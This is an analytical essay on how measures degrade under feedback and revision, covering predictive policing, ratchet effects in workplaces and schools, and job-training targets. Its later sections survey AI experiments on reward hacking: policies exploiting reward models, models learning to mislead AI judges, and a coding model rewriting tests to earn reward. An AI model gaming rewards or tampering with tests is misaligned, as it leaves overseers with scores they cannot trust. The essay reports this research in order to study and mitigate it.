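Some police departments use software to predict where crime will occur, then update it with incidents that their patrols discover. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn. Each day one officer visits area A or area B, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents recorded in each, and any incident the officer discovers is added to the record. If crime is equally common in both areas, this is a Pólya urn in which only some draws add a ball. The long-run split of patrols is then random, and its probability distribution depends on the initial records.

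If one area has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets all the patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, so a proportional split would be about 48 to 52. But the shift can be very slow. If both areas start with 100 recorded incidents, the model's average dynamics reach a two-to-one split only after about 300,000 more. Long before that, chance events early on can affect the split much more than the difference in crime does.

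Forgetting speeds this up, because an area that gets few patrols loses its old records without gaining new ones. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The area with the most crime ended up with all the patrols, although a share proportional to its crime would have been 56.7% in one comparison and 61.0% in another.

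Reports from residents help because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that area about 60% and 66% of patrols in the two comparisons. The reports remove the dependence on the initial records and most of the error.

Discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit an area corrects the remaining error. Suppose A gets 90% of patrols and crime is equally common in both areas. Police then discover nine incidents in A for every one in B. Discarding 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's leaves equal numbers, so the record grows in proportion to actual crime. Weighting each incident by the inverse of the visiting rate has the same effect, and survey statisticians have used such weights since 1952.

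Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial prediction program, by filtering incidents before feeding them to the program. They simulated 300 one-year runs for each comparison. The predictions varied widely between runs without the filter, but fluctuated noisily around the right split with it.

The filter discards the most incidents when patrols are most unequal. In the example it keeps 18% of incidents, but it would keep only 2% if A got 99% of patrols. It can't help if an area gets no patrols. It also assumes that police discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, though Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime data are often skewed by area and type of crime. An evaluator who looks for an AI system's failures mainly where earlier tests found some collects data in much the same way and could use the same weights.

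### Populations that remember

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of a music service whose listeners have been influenced by every playlist it has recommended to them. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, describe such a population with a *transition map*, which determines the new data from the current model and the previous data. For example, a tenth of people might respond to the new model each round while the rest stay as they were. In this setting, retraining has to reach a *stable pair* of a model and a data distribution, in which the model fits the data best and the data stay the same while the model is in use.

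Let *s* be a limit on how far the new data move when either the old data or the model moves by one unit. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable pair from any start if *s*(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Without memory, *s*β/γ below 1 was enough. They show with an example that the stricter condition is necessary in general. The outcome is 1 + *s* × the previous outcome + *s* × the prediction, and the owner predicts the previous outcome, so

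next outcome = 1 + 2*s* × previous outcome

This settles at 5 when *s* = 0.4 but grows without limit when *s* = 0.6, even though it would settle without memory. Keeping each prediction in place until the outcome settles doesn't stop the growth, because each refit then multiplies the distance from the stable point by *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 1.5 when *s* = 0.6.

The condition is much stricter than necessary for some populations. Since β is never smaller than γ, *s* has to be below ½. A population where some people respond and the rest don't meets this only if more than half respond each round. But slow responses can make retraining more stable. With a feedback coefficient of −1.5, retraining overshoots the stable point by more each round if everyone responds at once. If only a tenth of people respond each round, the distance from the stable point is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and retraining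 converges.

Memory that fades can therefore delay the result without changing it, but memory that never fades can change it permanently. Suppose websites never forget a technique in the example of the search engine that re-estimated how much weight to give a score they could game. The amount of gaming then depends on the highest weight the engine has ever used. An engine that starts at 0 re-estimates the weight as 1, which causes more gaming, and then drops to 0.5, where it stays with an average squared error of 0.5. An engine that starts at 0.68 stays there, with an error of 0.318. The first engine's error remains higher because its weight was once too high. The theorem gives no guarantee here because *s* is 1.

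If memory fades, a model's owner can wait for people to adjust to the current version before refitting it. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of borrowers, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Refitting every third round took more rounds to converge than refitting every round, but it needed fewer refits unless borrowers responded very strongly.

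### Benchmark hubs

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (October 2025), Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez measured how concentrated influence over AI benchmarks is. From a public registry of 248 benchmarks, they selected 134 with openly available papers, code and data. They gave each benchmark an authority score based on citations and stars from GitHub users, then divided the score among the authors' institutions. One of the 424 institutions held about 31% of all authority, and the top three held about 49%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything, was 0.89. By comparison, the most prolific model developer accounted for about 17% of models. Concentration seemed to be falling by about 14% a year, but the data were also consistent with no change.

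The reported figures are not all consistent. Cebrian and colleagues also report a Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squared shares) of 0.042 for institutions, but a single institution with a 31% share would contribute 0.096 by itself. Their checks for the effect of a benchmark's age also start from a Gini coefficient of 0.675, not 0.89. Influence is clearly uneven, but it is hard to say how uneven. A snapshot also can't show whether the leaders are ahead because they were early or because their benchmarks are better.

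Their simulation addresses the mechanism. At each step an evaluator arrives and, with a small probability, publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise the evaluator picks an existing one with probability proportional to

authority^1.5 × e^(−β × overuse)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for overuse. Each use of a benchmark adds one to its authority and one to its overuse, while the overuse of the others fades. The exponent makes reinforcement stronger than in the Pólya urn. Before the penalty is applied, a benchmark with 100 times the authority of another is 1,000 times as likely to be chosen.

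In model runs of 10,000 steps, Cebrian and colleagues found that one benchmark dominated when new ones almost never appeared, at every strength of the penalty for overuse in the range they tested (0 to 0.05). When the chance of a new benchmark at each step was above about 1 in 10,000, the concentration index fell below 0.2, almost regardless of the penalty. They conclude that new benchmarks matter far more than penalties.

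The formula suggests otherwise. A chance of 1 in 10,000 produces one new benchmark per run on average, but an index below 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks. The penalty is not weak either. At β = 0.05, a new benchmark used 150 times in a row is about as likely to be chosen next as an unused one with a single point of authority. With no penalty, the odds against choosing that unused benchmark over an incumbent with 5,000 points would be about 350,000 to 1. By this arithmetic, lock-in follows if either an alternative or a reason to leave the incumbent is missing. The penalty may have looked ineffective in the simulation because there was often nothing else to choose.

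### What breaking lock-in costs

An owner can discard the measure and build a new one from the goal. For the bank stuck at 0, this works only if the new prediction is above 0.23, and a cautious restart at 0.2 leads back to 0. The bank would have to offer terms that its own data don't justify, and at a prediction of 0.25 only 28% of firms would repay in the first round. Restarting also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. The people being measured may keep their gaming techniques after the restart or come to regard a loophole as an entitlement, whereas an AI developer can reset the model along with the measure.

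Running several measures in parallel preserves alternatives but gives up some of the benefit of a common standard. If the 100 developers had split evenly between the two benchmarks, A would now be worth 15 and B 24. The average, 19.5, is barely below the 20 that A reached alone, and the owner would have learned that B improves faster. If B had improved no faster than A, the average would have been 14.5, a large loss in exchange for that information.

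Intervening early is much cheaper. At the start, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the first developer to choose B, and B would need only about 2 in total before it could compete without help. After 100 developers have chosen A, the first subsidy must exceed 11 to have any effect, and the total comes to about 207 over 37 developers. Arthur warns that a large subsidy can drive out the dominant option, which is a problem for an owner who wants both to survive. Arthur also suggests that a central authority could pay for the exploration of promising but undeveloped technologies.

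A pilot can reduce the risk of switching, but only if the people in it respond like everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The paper's guarantees about generalization also weaken as predictions change behaviour more. In its example from German employment records, the model's results generalized less reliably to the whole population as more people were sent to job training on the basis of the predictions.

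## Evidence from people whose targets are revised

Theory predicts that people will hold back if a good result raises their next target. This is hard to check in a workplace, because an employer who sees low output can't tell whether a worker is slow or holding back. In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign each person's ability or measure it separately.

### Holding back in the laboratory

*Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (Cooper et al., 1999) reports an experiment that compared Chinese students with managers from the Chinese textile industry, who knew the problem from their own work. One player ran a firm with high or low productivity and chose how much to produce. Another played the planner, who saw the firm's output but not its productivity, and then set an easy or a tough target. A productive firm could get the easy target by producing less. Everyone played 36 games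 and switched roles after every six.

Most firms began by choosing the output that would have been best if the planner already knew how productive they were. The planners gave tougher targets to firms that produced more, and the productive firms gradually learned to imitate the unproductive ones. A sizable share of the productive firms still had not learned to do this in the last 12 games.

Paying students five times as much made them hold back sooner, but the higher pay made no difference by the end. When the instructions described factories and planners instead of using neutral terms, managers playing firms held back more in the later games, and managers playing planners responded more sharply to high output. The wording had no effect on how students played firms. People seem to learn to hold back, and to learn it more easily in a familiar setting.

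People also have little reason to hide how productive they are unless the planner actually raises their targets. In an experiment that Ananish Chaudhuri published in 1998, most of the productive players revealed their productivity at once, but the players who set the quotas seldom raised them afterwards.

In 2011, Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval tested competition as a possible remedy. Workers in their experiment chose high or low output, and the firm then chose how much to charge them for the right to work. Many able workers chose low output to avoid the higher charge. This almost stopped when the experimenters introduced competition, whether among firms for workers or among workers for firms. A firm that raises the charge for a worker who has proved able may lose that worker to a rival, and a worker who hides their ability may lose the job to someone else. Competition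 is less useful as a remedy where there is only one planner or regulator and the people it judges can't go elsewhere.

The players in all of these experiments only chose numbers, whereas Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, gave people real work. At Texas Tech University, 229 participants stuffed envelopes for the alumni association in two ten-minute periods, at 20 cents per envelope. One group was guaranteed that rate for both periods, and its output showed how much people could do when they had no reason to hold back. In another group, anyone who finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period was paid only 10 cents per envelope in the second.

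The threat was strong for average workers. Stopping at 29 envelopes instead of about 35 cost them $1.12 in the first period but protected $4.47 in the second.

In two further conditions, all seven members of a group got the lower rate if four or more of them went over 29. Some of these groups could talk privately for three minutes before starting.

| What decided the second rate | People | Average output, first period | Made 29 or fewer | Made exactly 28 or 29 |
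| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (rate fixed) | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Group's output | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Group's output, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

When the rate was fixed, 76% of people exceeded the threshold of 29, compared with 29% when the rate depended on their own output. If the two groups were equally able, about six in ten of those in the second group who could have exceeded the threshold held back.

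Judging the whole group almost removed the effect. Holding back protects a worker's rate only if exactly three of the other six go over. If each of them has a 76% chance of going over, this happens about 12% of the time. Holding back costs an average worker $1.12 and brings in $4.47 if it protects the rate, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 25%.

Cardella and Depew suggest that talking restored the effect by fostering cooperation, even though it left the incentive to free-ride in place. That incentive does remain if all seven agree to hold back, because any one of them can then break the agreement without triggering the cut. But if they agree that exactly four will hold back, those four have no such incentive, because any of them would trigger the cut by speeding up. In the groups that talked, 26 of the 49 people stayed at or below 29, which is just under four per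 group. Nobody recorded the conversations, so the closeness to four may be a coincidence. The evidence from these groups is also somewhat weaker than the table suggests, because people who have talked to one another are not independent cases. When Cardella and Depew compared whole sessions, the difference in median output from the fixed-rate group was statistically significant, but the difference in average output was borderline.

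Holding back also made people worse at the job. In the second period, people whose own output had set their pay rate made 39.8 envelopes on average, compared with 44.6 in the fixed-rate group. Lower pay could explain some of the gap, because 29% of the first group were now earning 10 cents. To check, Cardella and Depew ran another group of 51 people who all got 20 cents and then 10, whatever they produced. That group averaged 43.6, so the people whose output had set their rate were still 9% less productive, probably because they had practised less.

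An employer who based the next target on the first period's record would therefore have started from 29.4 envelopes, although people could make 34.6, and some of the hidden ability would never have developed. The experiment ended after the second period, so it can't show whether the loss lasts. It included only one revision, and the experimenters announced its terms in advance. Cooper's experiment also lacks a long sequence of revisions, because its 36 games all repeat the same one. They show how people learn to play, but not what happens when each new target builds on the last.

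Results from real workplaces are mixed. Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer ran an experiment at a tree-planting firm and found that workers planted less during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher rate later. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck looked for the ratchet effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers and found little evidence of it, though they had data only on the terms of the contracts.

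### A good year in North Carolina

From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid a bonus to the principal and all the teachers of a school if its pupils' test scores beat a target. The target was based on the same pupils' scores from the year before. This made it fairer to schools whose pupils arrived with low scores, but a good year also raised the next year's target.

Low effort alone is not enough to identify a ratchet effect. If every school expected to face the scheme forever, all of them would hold back by the same amount every year, and a badly designed target could produce the same pattern. Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, addressed this by comparing schools whose pupils leave after different grades. A good grade-five score raises the grade-six target. A school that runs to grade eight has to beat that target, and then the targets for grades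 seven and eight, while a school that ends at grade five does not.

Macartney's model shows how much this should matter. Suppose that a share γ of any gain in a pupil's score carries over to the next year's score, while the target rises by α for every point scored this year. An extra point in grade five then raises the grade-six score by γ and the grade-six target by α, so the school falls behind by α − γ. With γ = 0.7 and α = 0.9, the extra point costs 0.2 in grade six, 0.14 in grade seven and 0.098 in grade eight. Ignoring discounting, it is worth the following to the school:

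| Last grade in the school | Extra point in grade four | Extra point in grade five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Six | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Eight | 0.49 | 0.56 |

If α equalled γ, every entry would be 1 and nobody would have a reason to hold back. So a target can depend on past results without causing a ratchet effect, as long as it rises no faster than the results would. Macartney points out that a lower target would reduce the distortion but also lose some efficiency in the current year.

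The table also implies that schools ending at grade five should do better than longer ones, and that their advantage should be larger in grade five than in grade four. To test this, Macartney compared the two kinds of school before and after the reform, which removes any permanent difference between them. Macartney then compared the change in grade five with the change in grade four, which removes trends that affect a whole school. The result could still be misleading if something other than the bonus changed in one kind of school and in one grade at the same time. Macartney checked several such possibilities, including families moving between schools and later reforms, and rejected them.

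By this method, grade-five scores in schools ending at grade five were 4.7 to 5.9% of a standard deviation higher than in schools running to grade eight, and 3.9 to 5.6% higher than in schools ending at grade six. These differences are small, but research that Macartney cites finds that teachers account for only about 8 to 15% of a standard deviation in scores. Principals caused part of the gap by moving teachers between grades, and Macartney attributes more than half of it to effort.

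The method probably understates the full effect, because teachers in grade four of a longer school also have a reason to hold back, and the comparison subtracts their shortfall.

This is better evidence about the long run than a two-period experiment, since real schools faced a new target every year with money at stake. But the targets followed pupils' scores by a fixed, published formula, and no official changed the measure in response to what the schools were doing. The study therefore shows that revising targets by a fixed rule can leave performance permanently below what it could be, though not what happens when the rule-maker adapts too.

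### Job training, revised for two decades

American job training is probably the best-documented case of people working under revised targets. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 600 local agencies to train poor and unemployed people. The goal was to raise trainees' earnings and employment above what they would have been without the training. Nobody could observe that difference for an individual trainee, so the Department of Labor used simpler measures, such as the share of trainees who had a job when the agency closed their file. Agencies that met the standards set for these measures got extra money.

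Each agency chose when to close a trainee's file. Suppose 100 people finish their training and 60 have jobs. An agency that closes every file at once reports an employment rate of 60%. If it closes only the files of those with jobs and waits on the other 40, it reports 100% for now, and any of the 40 who later find work without any help count as successes. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke have traced how agencies used this freedom and how the department responded. Early on, agencies could keep unsuccessful trainees on their books so the failures didn't count. The department then required agencies to close each file within 90 days of the end of training.

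Agencies adapted by using the 90 days. Courty and Marschke (2004) found that agencies also timed their closures around the end of the programme year in June, because the standard was all-or-nothing. An agency with 80 successes in 100 closed files and a standard of 70% can close the files of another 14 jobless people and still pass, at 80 out of 114. An agency with no hope of passing can close all its files on jobless people, because failing by more brings no extra penalty and those files then won't count against the next year. Agencies in between do better to delay closing such files. Courty and Marschke also found evidence that this manoeuvring damaged the training as well as the statistics.

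In the late 1980s, the department added measures of employment and earnings 13 weeks after an agency closed the file. Agencies then had less to gain from choosing when to close a file, but they had a reason to help people only until the follow-up date. A new law replaced the programme in 2000, and the new measures included the change in a trainee's earnings from before training to after it. In the mid-2000s, the department replaced this measure with average earnings after training.

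| Measure | What an agency could do to score well |
| --- | --- |
| Employment when the file closes, no time limit | Leave the files of jobless trainees open |
| The same, with a 90-day limit | Use the full 90 days and clear the backlog in June |
| Employment and earnings 13 weeks later | Support people up to that date; enrol people with good prospects |
| Change in earnings | Enrol people whose earnings have just fallen |
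| Average earnings afterwards | Enrol people with good prospects |

The entries for the last three measures are inferred from the rules and do not show how far agencies used those opportunities. Each of the early revisions closed a loophole that agencies had been using. The later revisions switched from the level of earnings to the change in earnings and then back to the level, which looks more like a cycle.

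Whether any of this brought the measures closer to the goal depends on how well they tracked the benefit of training. A study from the late 1980s had randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 agencies either to a group that could enter the programme or to a control group that couldn't, so comparing the groups shows what the training achieved. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith used this study in 2002 and found that the short-term measures predicted the training's long-term effect on earnings and employment weakly at best, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

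The link is weak because earnings after training show how well people are doing, not how much difference the training made. Suppose one applicant would earn $400 a week without training and $410 with it, while another would earn $150 without it and $200 with it. The first scores higher on any measure of later earnings, but the second gains five times as much from the training. Moving the measurement from the closing date to 13 weeks later doesn't solve this problem. Measuring the change in earnings can also mislead, because people often enter training just after losing a job. If someone's pay has dropped from $400 to $200 and would have recovered anyway, the agency gets credit for a $200 gain that it did nothing to produce.

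In 2008, Courty and Marschke proposed a more direct test of whether agencies distort a measure, which is to see if its link with the goal weakens once money depends on it. They applied the test to the training programme and found evidence of distortion. A department that chose its next measure because it predicted the goal well in old data would therefore tend to find that it predicted the goal less well once money depended on it.

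### When a measure stops telling people apart

Even without a scandal, a measure can stop distinguishing good performers from bad ones because their scores bunch together over time. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described this in 1994 as the *performance paradox* and gave several reasons for it. People may really improve, or they may learn to improve only the number. The organisation may also replace its weak performers, or someone may conceal the differences that remain.

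The organisation then looks for a new measure that will show differences in performance, and Meyer and Gupta argue that it will tend to pick one only weakly correlated with the old one. If every training agency now places between 69 and 71% of its trainees, a measure closely tied to the placement rate will also give the agencies similar scores, so the organisation has to measure something different to tell them apart.

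A weak correlation between old and new measures could reflect progress, a cycle or drift. In the case of progress, agencies have become good at placing people, so it makes sense to move on to measuring how long the jobs last. In a cycle, performance on the old measure slips as soon as attention moves elsewhere, until someone brings the old measure back. In drift, each new measure distinguishes well between performers but is no more closely connected to the goal than the last one was.

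An organisation would notice a cycle if it kept recording its old measures, as a benchmark's owner can by scoring models on retired versions. Telling progress from drift is harder because it requires evidence about the goal itself.

I think the job-training record fits drift better than progress, with a partial cycle in how officials measured earnings. The revisions usefully made particular tricks harder. But the main weakness remained from the first standards to the return to average earnings more than twenty years later, because the measures still recorded how people were doing and not what the training had added. The evidence for this is strongest for the early years, since the randomised study covered applicants from the late 1980s. Without a new control group for each later measure, the department could not directly tell whether a revision had brought it closer to the goal.

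## Experiments and simulations with AI systems

Unlike the Department of Labor, researchers experimenting with AI systems can check whether each revision has brought the measure closer to the goal. This requires a trusted standard that is not used to train the model, such as a much larger reward model, a separate benchmark or a program that verifies proofs.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run in which nobody revised the measure. A model trained on medical questions against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks. Its trusted score rose to 31.2% at about step 240 and then declined, while its rubric score kept rising to 72%.

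The trusted standard is often another AI model, though, which can also fail. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that some models learned to write answers that mislead judges, which earned them high scores from the study's gold-standard judge. The same strategy also earned high scores on a widely used benchmark.

### Four rounds of simulated human feedback

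A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the training goes too far, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

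Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeating the process cures this. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. Each round went like this:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
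2. The large model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new small reward model learns from these choices.
4. The policy trains for 6,000 steps to raise its score from the small model.

Wolf and colleagues compared ways of carrying things over between rounds. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds in most settings. The "base policy" in the table is the model before any reward training.

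| Choice | Options | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons to learn from | Latest round; all rounds; a sample of constant size from all rounds | All rounds did best |
| Reward to optimize | Latest reward model; mean or lowest score of all so far; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts | Base policy; latest policy; a point in between | Base policy was most reliable |

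In the first round, policies that moved far from the base policy collapsed, and the large model scored their answers below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base could move just as far and keep a positive score. The gap between the small and large models' scores narrowed over time, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, leaving a small gap. Only one round came after the third, so the evidence for a plateau is weak.

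The average scores also make the small models look better than they were. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores, they found that in every round the mismatch grew again once the policy was producing answers unlike those the reward model had been trained on.

Keeping all the comparisons helped mainly because it gave the reward model more data, with 4,000 comparisons by round four instead of 1,000. When the sample size was held constant, mixing rounds did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Revision still helped without extra data, since the fourth round was clearly better than the first even with only the latest 1,000 comparisons, although this setting had four seeds instead of eight. The old comparisons stayed valid because the large model's preferences never changed.

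The policy's starting point mattered most after an early failure. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average score from the large model never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a point between the base and the previous round's policy improved the average from round to round, but the runs that had gone most wrong didn't recover. Restarting from the base limits such a failure to one round but discards any useful progress the policy had made.

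### Closing loopholes during training

Several projects in 2026 revised the measure while the policy was still training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories. Every five steps, a separate language model checked 32 recent answers for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to reward, and could add one penalty to a list. A smaller model then checked every new answer against the list and subtracted 0.5 for each match. The system dropped a penalty when no answer in a batch triggered it.

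An outside benchmark for each task served as the trusted standard. The table gives the best score during 200 steps and the score at the end:

| | Counselling: best | Counselling: end | Stories: best | Stories: end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and cut the later decline by about 60%. Part of the remaining decline may be noise, because the highest of many scores is usually due in part to luck.

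Penalties work only after a habit has appeared. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% without penalties, and grew in the same way with them until one targeted that habit. With only the reward model, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model. They expanded the original set of 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 more that showed the habits they had found, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the new policy's habits were mostly different from the old ones.

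This looks less hopeful than Wolf and colleagues' result, and I think the source of the new data explains much of the difference. Wolf and colleagues collected new judgements from the trusted standard in every round. In the counselling experiment, the preferred answer in each new pair was one that triggered no penalty and that the old reward model already scored highly. The new pairs therefore contained information about the known flaws but little else about what psychologists prefer. Accuracy on test pairs would not have revealed the new habits, because it was almost the same for the two reward models, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

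Rubrics are easier to edit than reward models, because each criterion is a sentence. *HarnessRL* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a rubric's scores with the rankings of a stronger AI judge. With a fixed rubric, 27.6% of answer pairs gave no usable contrast, and in another 34.0% the contrast didn't reliably track quality. The system rewrites misleading criteria during training, and it accepts a rewrite only if it lowers the current answers' score, since a rise could mean that the new criterion is easier to exploit. The system also adjusts which tasks the model being trained sees and gives the model temporary hints. By the end, the reward agreed with the stronger judge on 48.9% of pairs, compared with 38.4% for the fixed rubric, but about half of the pairs still gave the model no reliable guidance.

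The owner can also attack the rubric before any training. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a useless answer designed to score well, and an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the system revises the rubric, up to twice. Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics failed this test at first, though a rubric also fails if the honest answer wins by less than 0.20. Adding the attacks to a system that already revised its tasks and rubrics raised the score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points. Dai and colleagues let every task into training after at most two revisions, even if the attacker could still beat its rubric, so they did not test whether the revisions would ever end.

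### Endless patching, and few clear cycles

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for profitable strategies under 72 sets of simulated rules. After each iteration, the system turned every successful loophole strategy into a new rule, and a strategy that broke a rule earned nothing. Thirty-two of the rule sets reproduced real regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The model rediscovered about 61% of those loopholes and tended to find them in their historical order.

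Liu and colleagues conclude that this process does not converge, because each patch sends the search toward subtler loopholes. Their design makes this likely. A strategy earned full credit only if it beat the best result so far, which rewarded the model for continuing to search. The system also kept banning strategies without correcting the outcome score that rewarded them. Because patches never expired, banned strategies couldn't return, so the experiment could show an endless search but not a true cycle.

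The closest result to a reported oscillation comes from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), in which a text generator and a judge train against each other. In an experiment with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the rate at which the generator fooled the judge repeatedly dropped and recovered. Two learners circling an equilibrium could produce these swings, but so could noise or an unstable training method. The same strategies returning in the same order would be better evidence of a cycle.

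A model's behaviour can also swing back and forth when nobody revises the measure. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding model that could earn its reward by solving problems or by rewriting the tests. It began by rewriting the tests, but its solutions usually failed the new ones, so it switched to trying to solve the problems. When that stopped increasing its reward, it went back to rewriting tests, using a different technique. Someone who saw only how often the model tampered with the tests could easily mistake these changes for a reaction to a revised measure.

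A revision process can stop when nobody adapts to the revisions. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model revise a rubric for emotional-support conversations and kept the changes that improved the rubric's score on a fixed quality formula. No model was being trained against the rubric. It grew from 7 to 11 criteria, and the process stopped after round 11, the fourth in a row without improvement. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which revises a rubric and its test conversations together, also leaves training to future work.

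*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other may converge on a form of reward hacking that the evaluator can't detect.

Most of these experiments are also short. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports that its models kept improving for over 250 training steps, whereas only 45 steps were reported for the problem-solver in an earlier system used for comparison. A cycle longer than the experiment would look like steady progress or steady decline.

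### Proof agents and a benchmark that gets harder

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean, which removes one source of scoring error. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write such proofs and can rewrite their own code. The agents can't change the part of the system that verifies proofs, so only valid proofs count, but the set of problems changes from round to round.

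The benchmark holds 76 problems at three levels, from one-step exercises to problems from the Putnam, a university competition. If the best agent of a generation solves more than 30% of the benchmark, the system retires up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. It replaces each retired problem with one from the next level if the best agent solves at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise with a new one from the same level.

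The best agent then takes the revised benchmark, and the change in its score updates a difficulty coefficient. If its score falls from 40% to 32%, for example, the coefficient rises by a factor of 1.25. An agent's adjusted score is its solve rate times the coefficient. Agents with higher adjusted scores are more likely to become parents of new agents, but already having many offspring lowers an agent's chance of being chosen.

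On 244 separate problems that played no part in selection, the original agent solved 12.7%. The best agent after 15 generations solved 45.1%, compared with 32.0% for the best agent from a run with a fixed benchmark. (A hand-designed system built on a different language model solves 99.2% of the same problems.) Progress was very uneven:

| Generation | Solve rate on its own benchmark | Difficulty coefficient | Adjusted score | Solve rate on separate problems |
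| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| 13 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
| 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

The generation 9 agent had almost the same adjusted score as the generation 2 agent, but it solved less than a third as many of the separate problems, and fewer than the original agent. Li and colleagues attribute the uneven path to the system selecting agents for their results on the current benchmark, not on the separate problems.

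The coefficient probably made this worse. The best agent in a generation owes its score partly to luck, so its score would tend to fall on a second attempt even if the problems were no harder. The formula counts that fall as added difficulty, and the errors multiply from one revision to the next.

Some of the agents' rewrites also made results worse. One agent that allowed itself 20 to 25 attempts per problem solved only 3 of 76 because its prompts became too long. Successful agents mostly wrote a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again.

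It is less clear that the changing benchmark caused the better result. Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the changing-benchmark run on the separate problems and only two from the fixed run, so the changing benchmark had more chances to produce a high score. This may not matter much, because the winning agent also had the highest adjusted score of the agents they list. An owner could therefore have picked it without the extra tests.

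The bigger problem is that the researchers ran each version only once. They argue that the fixed benchmark stopped pushing agents to improve once the agents had mastered part of it. But the run with the changing benchmark produced an agent that scored 38.9% in generation 2, when the benchmark was only about 11% harder than at the start. That accounts for 26 of the 32 percentage points the run eventually gained. A lucky early rewrite could explain much of the lead, and only repeated runs could rule that out.

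### A simulated market for AI evaluation

These experiments have one owner and one kind of optimizer, but real benchmarks also influence customers, investors and regulators. The simulation in which Dave and colleagues made test questions private includes all three. Its six developers, 51 groups of users, evaluator, regulator, media outlet and four types of funder interact over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, and in others fixed rules do.

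In the simulation, each developer's AI system has a hidden true level in each of six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each benchmark has a hidden weight for every ability. A published score is the best noisy measurement so far, so it can never fall. User satisfaction depends on the true abilities and on how much each group of users needs them. Developers see only the scores, and they adjust their guesses about the weights when a score differs from what they expected.

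When language models made the decisions, private questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, they widened it on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. This happened because the private questions weight abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. Suppose a system has a level of 50 in knowledge and 80 in reasoning, and a clinical benchmark puts 65% of its weight on knowledge and 35% on reasoning. The system scores 60.5. If the private version splits the weight equally, the score rises to 65, although the system is no more useful to doctors.

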